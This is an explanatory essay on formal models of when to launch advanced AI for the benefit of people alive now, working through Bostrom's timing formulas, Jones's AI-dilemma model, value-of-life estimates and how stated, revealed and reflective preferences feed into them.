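# Actual, revealed and reflective preferences of living people in models of AI development timing

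## What a timing model must assume about the people alive now

A small group of philosophers and economists has built formal models of when the world should launch advanced AI if the aim is to do best by the people alive today. Advanced AI here means systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, when they are more capable still, superintelligence. A timing model is used to find the launch date that scores best on a stated measure of value. An earlier launch could bring cures and longer lives to more of the people now living, while a later one gives researchers time to make the systems safer. Waiting may therefore lower the catastrophe probability, the chance that the launch kills everyone, but people go on dying in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts ordinary deaths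 at 170,000 a day and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only effects on people who already exist count. This excludes future generations but leaves open what would be best for the people alive now. A modeller could count the years they can expect to live, ask them what they want, observe what they do when their own lives are at stake, or try to work out what they would endorse after careful thought. These methods can give different results even for the same person.

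Suppose Ruth, a retired woman of seventy, tells a pollster that AI companies should slow down. The same year, she pays for a heart operation that has a 5% chance of killing her, because she can expect about fifteen more years with it and about five without it. If she had a month to read about AI and question experts who disagree, she might change her view in either direction. Ruth and her figures are invented, but she is not unusual.

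### Which preferences count, and what counts as evidence of them

Ruth's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which of her preferences should count. Her actual preferences are what she wants now, without any correction. Her reflective preferences are what she would want if she were informed, reasoned without errors and had time to think. The second question is how anyone can find out what she prefers. Her reply to the pollster is a stated preference, which is what she says she wants. Her operation is evidence of a revealed preference, which is what a real choice implies she wants, given what she believed when she made it.

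Stated and revealed preferences are therefore evidence about reflective ones rather than alternatives to them, and either can come before or after the month of study. If Ruth spent the month on her surgeon's past results and then cancelled the operation, her choice to cancel would be a better guide to her reflective preferences than the booking was. If she spent it on AI and then told the pollster "slow down" a second time, her second answer would be a better guide than her first. Even so, a month of study falls well short of full information. Nobody observes reflective preferences directly, and philosophers dispute how far anyone can infer them.

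What people say about AI timing is hard to use as evidence of their preferences for several reasons, some of which Bostrom lists in a footnote. People hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be afterwards. They may also misunderstand their own interests or adjust their answers to sound respectable. Ruth's decision to have the operation is less likely to be distorted by a wish to sound respectable, since she spends her own money on it and may die. But it depends just as much on her beliefs. If the surgeon told her the risk of death was 1% when it was actually 5%, her consent shows that she would accept a 1% risk.

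What Ruth wants for herself also differs from what she wants for others. The operation endangers only her, while a failed launch of advanced AI would also kill her twenty-year-old granddaughter. However clear Ruth's consent to surgery is, a modeller can learn from it what risks she will run with her own life, but very little about the risks she would accept for her granddaughter's. The surgical analogy is weakest here. Bostrom grants that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timeline than they would out of self-interest alone.

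An older dispute about what welfare is underlies all this. On one account, welfare consists of experience, so Ruth's life goes well to the extent that it feels good to her. On another, it consists of satisfied preferences, so her life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels the difference. On a third, certain goods, typically including health, friendship and knowledge, improve her life even if she does not care for them. Her reply to the pollster matters in a different way on each account. If welfare is experience, the reply is at most a clue to what would make her future pleasant, and she could be wrong. If welfare is satisfied preferences, fulfilling her wish is itself good for her, unless only reflective preferences count, or only preferences about her own life. On the list account, another thirty healthy years could be good for her even if she insists that she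 has had enough.

### The numbers that go into a model

Health economists measure life in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is, with 1 for full health. If Ruth regards ten years with a painful hip as worth eight years without the pain, each of the ten has a weight of 0.8 and together they make 8 QALYs. These weights already often rest on stated preferences. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers imply a weight of at least eleven-twelfths for a year in their current health. The surrogates who answered on their behalf underestimated their reluctance to trade time for health, which is a reason for caution about guessing old people's values from outside.

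The mortality hazard is the yearly rate at which people die. Simple timing models assume it is the same at every age, so average remaining lifespan is one divided by the hazard. Ruth's fifteen years after the operation correspond to a hazard of one in fifteen, or 6.7% a year, and the forty years that Bostrom assumes for the average living person correspond to 2.5%. The actual hazard rises with age. A woman of seventy in a rich country has roughly a 2% chance of dying within the year, and a woman of ninety has a far higher one. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of humanity and less than a third of the 2.5% in the simple model. A constant hazard therefore gives the right average remaining lifespan but overstates the risk of dying during a short delay.

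A discount rate lowers the value of future life-years because they come later. At 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years away counts for half as much as one now. Someone discounts in this sense if they would rather have a week's holiday this summer than the same week next summer, even though they are certain of being alive and well for both. Doubt about surviving until next summer belongs in the mortality hazard, and including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

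Risk aversion, written as gamma in the models, measures how fast extra life loses value as a person has more of it. Someone who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 is risk-averse about money. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them at once on tails, even with an added $10,000. In his main specification, the value of *x* years is proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − gamma. Doubling a person's remaining life doubles its value when gamma is zero, but multiplies it by 1.67 when gamma is 0.26, the middle figure he derives from health economics, and by only 1.04 when gamma is 0.95.

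The table shows how much these numbers affect the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching now beats never launching. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The table applies that assumption, and a much more modest one, to Ruth after her operation. It counts only her life, and applies gamma as if each life expectancy were a definite number of years.

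| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Ruth's acceptable-risk threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, every year equal | 98.9% |
| 1,400 years, gamma of 0.26 | 96.5% |
| 1,400 years, discount rate of 3% | 68% |
| 1,400 years, gamma of 0.95 | 20% |
| 25 years, every year equal | 40% |
| 25 years, each twice as good as a year now | 70% |

Quality of life makes a large difference only when the gain in years is small. If people could expect another 1,400 years of life, making each year twice as good would raise the threshold only from 98.9% to 99.5%.

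### Where Ruth's three answers enter

Ruth accepted a 5% risk of death from the operation to triple her remaining years, which on Bostrom's specification is sensible for anyone whose gamma is below about 0.95. If she would also refuse the coin flip, her gamma is above zero. Between those limits, her acceptable-risk threshold for an AI launch ranges from about 20% to nearly 99%. So even a real choice with her life at stake rules out only the most risk-averse values of gamma. A modeller would learn far more from the highest risk she would have accepted. If that were 40%, gamma would be about 0.54 and the threshold about 88%. But surgeons do not offer patients a range of risks, so somebody would have to ask her, and her answer would be another stated preference.

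Ruth's reply to the pollster, "slow down", contains no number. A modeller could simply count it as a vote for a later date, or could ask what Ruth would have to believe for waiting to increase her own life expectancy. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining catastrophe probability each year. If Ruth's annual risk of death is one in fifteen, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date favours waiting only if the catastrophe probability today is above roughly 38%. At that level, waiting a year improves the odds of a good launch by about 6%, and she has about a 6% chance of dying before the launch. With a more realistic annual risk of death of 2%, the threshold falls to about 15%. Her answer therefore needs only moderate worry about AI at the 2% risk, but the one-in-fifteen risk would make her look like a pessimist or someone who has misjudged her interests.

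Or Ruth may have been thinking of her granddaughter. If the girl can expect sixty more years of life, the catastrophe probability is 20%, and the hazards are still constant, the best delay is about four years for her and zero for Ruth. The gap would be much wider with the real death rates of twenty-year-olds, which are tiny. If Ruth did have her granddaughter in mind, a modeller who read her reply as a statement about her own prospects would wrongly infer that she fears AI or dislikes risk.

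The month of study could change both Ruth's beliefs and how she weighs outcomes. If it lowered her estimate of the catastrophe probability from 50% to 10%, the best delay for her own sake would shrink from two and a half years to none (again with the constant hazard). If it persuaded her that the promised medicine would restore youth, where she had pictured decades of frailty, she might put a higher quality weight on those years. She might also decide that her granddaughter's safety matters more than her own extra time, or that she minds dying less than she had supposed. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief about risk, but it is much less clear what could show that Ruth now weighs her own life against the girl's correctly and did not before. Anyone who bases a model on reflective preferences needs some view about that.

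### The proposals to slow down in late 2026

These questions became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He hoped this might allow "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. He also wanted more time for public deliberation, which would give people like Ruth something closer to her month. He described the harm of delay too, recounting that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

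On 30 November both men made more definite proposals. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. For the whole industry, Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and a government power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He did not propose a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

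Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued from a different value, human control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control of their future. Republic World quotes the company as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up that control. A count of life-years leaves out control, so to include it a modeller would have to find out how many years of life people like Ruth would trade for it.

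Some critics found the November measures feeble. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers only to slow down. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A company in a race chooses its speed in light of its rivals' speed, so its conduct is poor evidence of what it would choose if everyone had to slow down together. The acceleration therefore need not reveal a preference for speed that contradicts Anthropic's stated preference for caution. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say directly whether an indefinite pause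 would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties.

The proposed waits are short compared with a human lifetime. About 15 million people, or roughly 0.2% of those alive, die in 90 days. Even if a legal waiting period delayed the launch by the full 90 days, a simple count of life-years, with 1,400 years of life in prospect, would favour the wait provided it cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. Ruth, whose risk of death is 2% a year, would need a cut closer to half a point if she considered only herself.

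## Formal models that count the life-years of living people

The calculation for a 90-day wait compares the years people can expect without advanced AI with the years they could expect after a successful launch. Bostrom arrived at this comparison by disputing an analogy. Several writers had likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for very little. Bostrom thinks a ​better comparison is a heart patient considering surgery. Without treatment, she faces a small daily risk of death that slowly rises, while surgery concentrates a much larger risk in a single day. Bostrom assigns numbers to the factors that determine whether and when she should have it, including how much risk she will tolerate, how she weighs later years against earlier ones, how much better she would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon is on the way.

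A patient, however, decides for herself when to have an operation. When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader, Jan Kulveit, objected that in the models a utilitarian planner picks the date and the patient's preferences play no part. Bostrom replied that an analyst can lay out the trade-offs without settling who should make the decision. His reply is fair but incomplete, because the planner still needs a discount rate and a degree of risk aversion, and these have to come from somebody.

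The paper is a working draft. The LessWrong copy was still at version 1.0 in August 2026, and the copy on Bostrom's website has the same version number, but the two differ in at least one place. Bostrom writes on his website that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

### Launching now or never

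The first model compares launching today with never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average living person has 40 more years without a launch, which he gets by subtracting the median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding down. He assumes 1,400 more years after a successful launch, which corresponds to a death rate of about 0.07% a year. If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, launching today gives each person (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives 40. Launching today gives the higher average when *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

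Smaller medical gains lower the threshold a great deal. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if each year were also twice as good as a year now. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out accident prevention, cures for suicidal depression, and more exotic possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. He also admitted on LessWrong that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily".

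Bostrom told one reader that the 97% figure does not show such a risk to be acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level. The figure is also a probability of human extinction, not of misalignment, so a misaligned system that let people live would not count as a catastrophe. Because the model works with averages, it gives the same value to a launch in which everybody faces a 97% chance of death together and one in which 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The reader who pointed this out thought most people would find the second launch monstrous. Bostrom correctly answered that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand, but a count of life-years does not reflect that objection.

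The worst outcome in the model is zero further years, but another LessWrong reader thought that getting alignment nearly right would probably lead to servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a tenth of failed launches left everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 88%. If all failed launches did, it would fall to 49%.

### Choosing a date

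Few people who want more time for safety work want AI never to arrive, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom answers it in Appendix A with a formula that takes four inputs. The values below are for one worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | Yearly death rate before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| m₁ | Yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or 0.07% |
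| p₀ | Catastrophe probability if the launch happened today | 50% |
| g | Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | 5% |
| r | The same progress as a continuous rate, −ln(1 − g) | 0.0513 |
| T | Delay that gives the most expected life-years | 8.8 years |

After *t* years the catastrophe probability has fallen to p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected life-years are the years they live before the launch, plus 1,400 further years multiplied by both the chance that they survive until then and the chance that the launch succeeds.

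E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × (1/m₁)

The best delay is the point at which this total stops rising:

T = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In the worked case it is 1.57. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.45, by 0.0513 gives a best delay of 8.8 years, by which time the risk has fallen from 50% to 32%. Another year of safety work would then raise the chance of success by about 2.4% of its current value, while 2.5% of people would die during that year. The small difference is the value of the year people live while waiting. Life expectancy is 774 years with this delay and 700 with an immediate launch.

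The peak is very flat, though. A delay of 15 years still gives 752 expected years, and any delay up to about 21 years gives more than launching at once. In this case, someone who prefers to wait 15 years gives up only 3% of their life expectancy, a small loss in exchange for peace of mind or anything else the formula leaves out.

The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and the work is soon done when progress is fast. Bostrom tabulates the delay for several rates. For a starting risk of 50%, he gets an immediate launch if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, 9.4 years if it removes 10%, 3.9 years if it removes half, and a year if it removes 99%. A LessWrong reader who recoded the model found an error in one cell of the table. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the paper gives a delay of 14.3 years, but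 it should be about 31.4. The formula confirms the correction, and 14.3 is the right answer for the neighbouring cell, with a risk of 80%. The error does not affect any of Bostrom's conclusions.

With a post-launch lifespan of a million years instead of 1,400, the formula still gives a delay of 8.2 years in the worked case. This contradicts a different reader's argument that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the answer for all but extreme inputs. Once the lifespan is long, the best delay depends on the chance of reaching it, and waiting improves one part of that chance while reducing another. If people could expect only 60 years after a launch, the best delay would rise to about 30 years.

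The death rate before launch affects the delay more than the choice of any particular centuries-long lifespan. Replacing the model's 2.5% with the actual rate of just under 0.8% lengthens the delay in the worked case from 8.8 years to about 28. That is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the right figure lies between the two. Bostrom's constant 2.5% rate therefore shortens the delay considerably, for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

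Bostrom's formula has a forerunner in a 2021 model by D. Binder, which he credits in a footnote. Binder weighs the risk that humanity dies out while it waits against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at the same proportional rate as the background risk is reducing humanity's chance of survival. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, the launch should wait until its own risk is down to about 1%. Bostrom's formula has the same structure, but the danger of waiting is the death of individuals, at 2.5% a year. With the same safety progress, he would launch at a risk of 19%, and nearly all of the difference comes from counting the deaths of living people instead of the extinction of the species.

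### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each of which changes the delay considerably. The table shows the results of applying his formulas to the worked case, which he does not report himself. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 15.3 years | 23% |
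| Life after the launch twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Gamma of 0.26 | 9.1 years | 31% |

At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as carrying on without one, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. Discounting barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon, and the best delay grows from under nine years to more than fifteen.

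Making life after the launch twice as good shortens the delay, because people then lose something by waiting even if they survive the wait. This effect is limited, since no improvement benefits someone whom the launch kills. In the worked case, making later life ten times as good cuts the delay to about five months, and a large enough improvement would remove it. If the starting risk were 60%, however, no improvement could reduce the delay below about three years.

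Knowing that people are impatient is not enough to show whether they should want AI sooner, because a higher discount rate can either shorten or lengthen the best delay in Bostrom's model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and life after AI arrives is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. If life is no better after AI arrives, the same change lengthens the delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. It also lengthens the delay when safety progress is very slow, even if life becomes twice as good.

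Risk aversion generally favours waiting. In Appendix D, Bostrom applies his risk-aversion curve to a person's total discounted, quality-adjusted years and compares the average result for different launch dates. Changing gamma from 0.26 to his low value of 0.15 or high value of 0.35 alters the delays only modestly. An alternative curve, on which risk aversion increases with the stakes, gives similar results.

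Some of the longer waits have little to do with safety. With a risk of 50% and safety work that removes only 0.1% of it a year, Bostrom's delay at a gamma of 0.26 is 1.9 years, during which the risk falls only to 49.9%. People in the model badly want a couple of certain years before taking the risk, because the model counts their life-years only from the day of the decision. Someone who dies that day has a total of zero, however long they have already lived, and the first few days above zero are extremely valuable on Bostrom's curve.

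This also gives some support to another LessWrong reader's worry that if the model prescribes a delay and people rerun it every year, they might never launch. With a gamma of zero the worry is mistaken, since after a year the risk has fallen and the remaining delay in the worked case is 7.8 years. But in the last row of the table, people who waited the full 9.1 years and then reran the model would find that they should wait about two more years, because the new run would not count the nine years they had just lived.

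### The highest risk worth accepting

Risk aversion changes the now-or-never threshold much more than it changes the timing. Write V₀ for a person's expected life without AI and V₁ for their expected life after a successful launch, both in discounted, quality-adjusted years. Never launching is worth V₀ raised to the power 1 − gamma. Launching now is worth V₁ raised to the same power, multiplied by the chance of success, because immediate death contributes nothing. Launching is better when

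p < 1 − (V₀/V₁)^(1 − gamma)

The thresholds below are calculated from Bostrom's inputs. They do not appear in his paper, but they agree with the rows of his tables that assume no progress in safety.

| Assumptions | Gamma 0 | Gamma 0.26 | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, equal quality | 97% | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| 3% discount rate, equal quality | 44% | 35% | 25% | 6% |
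| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 72% | 61% | 47% | 12% |

The 97% figure depends on the value judgments that a year in the distant future counts as much as this one and that the thousandth year of a life counts as much as the first. Someone who discounts at 3% and has a gamma of 0.5 would accept a 25% risk. That is still far more than most people would knowingly accept for anything short of a cure for a fatal disease, although on Bostrom's view of the human condition, advanced AI offers such a cure.

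At a gamma of 1 or more, the threshold drops to zero, because the value of a life falls towards minus infinity as its length approaches zero. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death then outweighs 1,400 years, or any other finite gain. Nobody behaves this way, since a person with such preferences would not cross a road even to collect a lottery prize. The result shows that the curve is unrealistic for lives of near-zero length. It does not necessarily mean that very cautious people should oppose AI at any level of risk. In Charles Jones's economic models, gamma applies to consumption, and a value above 1 does not have this effect.

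Counting the years a person has already lived removes the problem, but it also greatly changes some of the other results. Suppose a thirty-year-old has 40 years left, or 1,400 after a successful launch, and the curve applies to their whole life. Dying today then gives a total of 30 years instead of zero. With no discounting, the threshold rises from 30% to 81% at a gamma of 0.9, and from zero to 78% at a gamma of 1. Even at a gamma of 2, it is 42%. At Bostrom's own gamma of 0.26, it rises only slightly, from 93% to 95%. Whether past years should count depends on what makes a life go well, which studies of how people trade off future years cannot settle alone.

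Bostrom applies his curve to expected totals rather than to actual lives. Two people who can each expect 40 years may get 5 and 75, and an evaluator who disliked short lives would mind that spread, but the formula treats both as 40. This matters little for the choice between launching now and never launching. With constant death rates and no discounting, lifespans vary in the same proportion before and after a launch, so the spread cancels out and the top row of the table doesn't change. In the middle row, applying the curve to actual lives would raise 35% to 37%, 25% to 29% and 6% to 8%. The averaging hides more in the choice of how long to wait, because someone who dies in the third year of a nine-year delay gains nothing from the launch, but the expected total spreads the gain over everyone.

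### Pausing once the system exists

The model so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, which Bostrom doubts. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it in confinement, watch how it fails and use it to work on safety. Bostrom therefore splits the timeline into a phase before the system exists and a deliberate pause between its completion and its release.

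In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then at 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. He does not estimate these rates from data. At these rates, the risk falls by about 30% in the first three and a half months and by nearly half within 1.3 years. The best pause tends to end when one of these stages does, because further waiting then removes risk more slowly. If the system is ready today and the rate in the five-year stage is 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. At the fastest rate, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed as a legal waiting period would remove roughly a fifth to a quarter of the risk.

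Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the first phase. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, safety work meanwhile removes 5% of the risk a year, and the starting risk is 50%. The best plan is to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. This result is the basis of his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model uses the preferences from the last row of the earlier table (a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and a gamma of 0.26). The additional haste comes entirely from a prediction about when safety research will be most productive, so a person with the same values who doubted that prediction would have no reason to hurry.

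The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate during it. If death rates fell to the post-launch level as soon as AGI existed, perhaps through separate medical advances, the best pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. If death rates doubled, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. A cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would therefore weaken the case for haste considerably. Bostrom accepts this but expects such a cure to come slowly, because clinical trials take years.

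A further model separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. The planner treats initial risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the system is tested, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. If the system is ready today, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%.

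When tests are available, the planner doesn't fix a launch date in advance but launches after a run of passes and waits after failures. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off on balance. These results assume that whoever is in charge will stop when a test goes badly.

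Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the timing of AI in this way. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes or less scrupulous countries, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that progress would resume with a dangerous jump. He finds a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive because it would end on its own when a rival caught up. For these reasons, he says the models do not on their own support any particular policy.

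### Which inputs are facts and which are values

The death rates, the starting risk and the pace of safety progress are matters of fact, even if nobody knows them well. The 1,400 years is a conjecture about medicine. The discount rate and gamma express what people care about, or ought to. Quality weights require both a factual forecast of life after a launch and a value judgment about how good that life would be. No measurement could show that the underlying decision to count only the life-years of people now living is correct. Bostrom does not endorse this approach as the whole truth. He told readers on LessWrong that it might be one component of a more plausible view, and that he was examining it separately because ethics may be too complicated to tackle all at once.

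Disagreements about facts can affect the preferred date more than disagreements about values. In the worked case with life-years only, lowering the starting risk from 50% to 20% removes the delay, which is a larger change than a 3% discount rate makes. So two people with the same values may favour different dates.

The paper also treats preferences unevenly. Bostrom introduces risk aversion by saying that most people's "actual current preferences" may give less weight to additional years as a life gets longer, and he takes his value for gamma from health economics studies. He offers no comparable evidence that living people discount their own future at 3%. He also does not ask them whether a count of life-years, even one adjusted for risk aversion or discounted, measures what they want from AI.

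Bostrom explains in footnote 14 why he is cautious about asking them. What people say about timing may not match what would be best for them in the narrow sense that the models use. Besides the beliefs, family ties and wish to sound respectable that complicate Ruth's answer, he mentions concern for generations not yet born, the hope of gaining glory, profit or influence from an early launch, and views on stranger matters that the paper sets aside, such as whether we live in a simulation.

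A modeller should not treat all these reasons alike. If Ruth says "slow down" because she has been misinformed about the risk, or because her friends would disapprove of any other answer, a modeller has grounds for discounting her reply and calculating on her behalf. If she says it because she loves her granddaughter, the modeller has no error to correct, because she wants something that the life-year count omits. Using the formula instead of her reply would then replace her values with a simpler set.

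## What people's choices reveal about risk and the value of life

If Ruth's reply to the pollster is hard to interpret, a modeller can look at what people give up to be safer. Economists have done this for decades, mostly by comparing jobs. Suppose that roofers face a yearly risk of death 1 in 10,000 higher than painters do, and that employers pay them $1,420 a year more for otherwise similar work. Ten thousand roofers together then earn an extra $14.2 million a year for a risk that kills, on average, one of them each year. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small changes in risk, and it does not mean that any roofer would agree to die for $14.2 million.

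The jobs are invented, but the total is an official American figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The rise reflects only adjustments for prices and incomes, because the department still uses the average of nine wage studies it calculated in 2013. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists the studies it rejected, including two whose estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million it found implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average by about 40%.

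Economists also study what people pay for safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors, but these purchases are harder to interpret. Someone who buys a $50 helmet values it at $50 or more, but the purchase doesn't show how much more, and she may have chosen it partly for its style. To infer a value from seat belt use, economists have to guess how much the time and inconvenience of wearing one matter to people.

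### From a wage premium to a limit on catastrophe

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the value of a statistical life to work out what risk of extinction would be worth running for faster economic growth. He starts with $10 million for a forty-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption was about $40,000, so a year of life was worth roughly six years' consumption. The ratio is almost the same, 6.3, if the newer official figure of $14.2 million is divided by 40 years and then by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. A journal published Jones's paper as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, but the results below are from the working paper.

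Jones needs one more ingredient, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. This is gamma again, but here it applies to consumption, whereas Bostrom applies it to years of life. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and being dead counts as zero, the value of a year of life is

u(c) = 6 + ln c, when gamma is 1 (economists call this log utility)

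u(c) = 7 − 1/c, when gamma is 2

Both formulas give today's average life a value of 6 and give the same value to a small pay rise. They differ only when people become much richer. The value then keeps growing slowly with a gamma of 1, but with a gamma of 2 it can never pass 7, however much people consume.

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and must decide how long to run it. In this model, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

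| Gamma | Running time | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, for any gamma in the table. A 2% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption, and the AI adds only 10%. Jones calls both of his risk figures "completely made up", so the table is more useful for comparing its rows than for making decisions.

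The effect of gamma is easier to see with a one-off risk. If launching AI raises consumption to *c* for good and kills everyone with probability *p*, the highest acceptable *p* satisfies (1 − p) × u(c) = 6. With a gamma of 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of life from 6 to 7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A tenfold rise in consumption is enough to justify a risk of 13%. With log utility, the same tenfold rise increases the value of life to 8.3 and justifies a risk of about 28%, and the highest acceptable risk approaches 100% as consumption grows.

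Ordinary growth lowers these limits. If consumption would rise by 2% a year without AI, people in Jones's second model would get half of the possible gain from unlimited wealth anyway, and the 14% limit falls to 7.1%. In that model, AI can also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The model gives the following limits on a one-off risk.

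| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Once gamma is 2 or more, longer life accounts for nearly all of the acceptable extinction risk. Halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk even if consumption never changed, because at Jones's effective discount rate of 1% it increases the discounted length of a life by a third. Jones says mortality cuts and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the falling value of extra money doesn't affect the comparison between them. This brings his results much closer to Bostrom's than their starting points would suggest. If AI extended life expectancy to Bostrom's 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model at a gamma of 2 would rise from 30% to 50%.

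Jones's planner also values people not yet born, whom the model includes by subtracting a birth rate from the discount rate. The two rates affect the results only through their difference, which is 1%, so the same limits hold for living people alone if they discount their own future at 1%. Jones obtains a limit of 91% by lowering the difference below zero. For living people alone, this would mean valuing a year in the distant future more than the present year.

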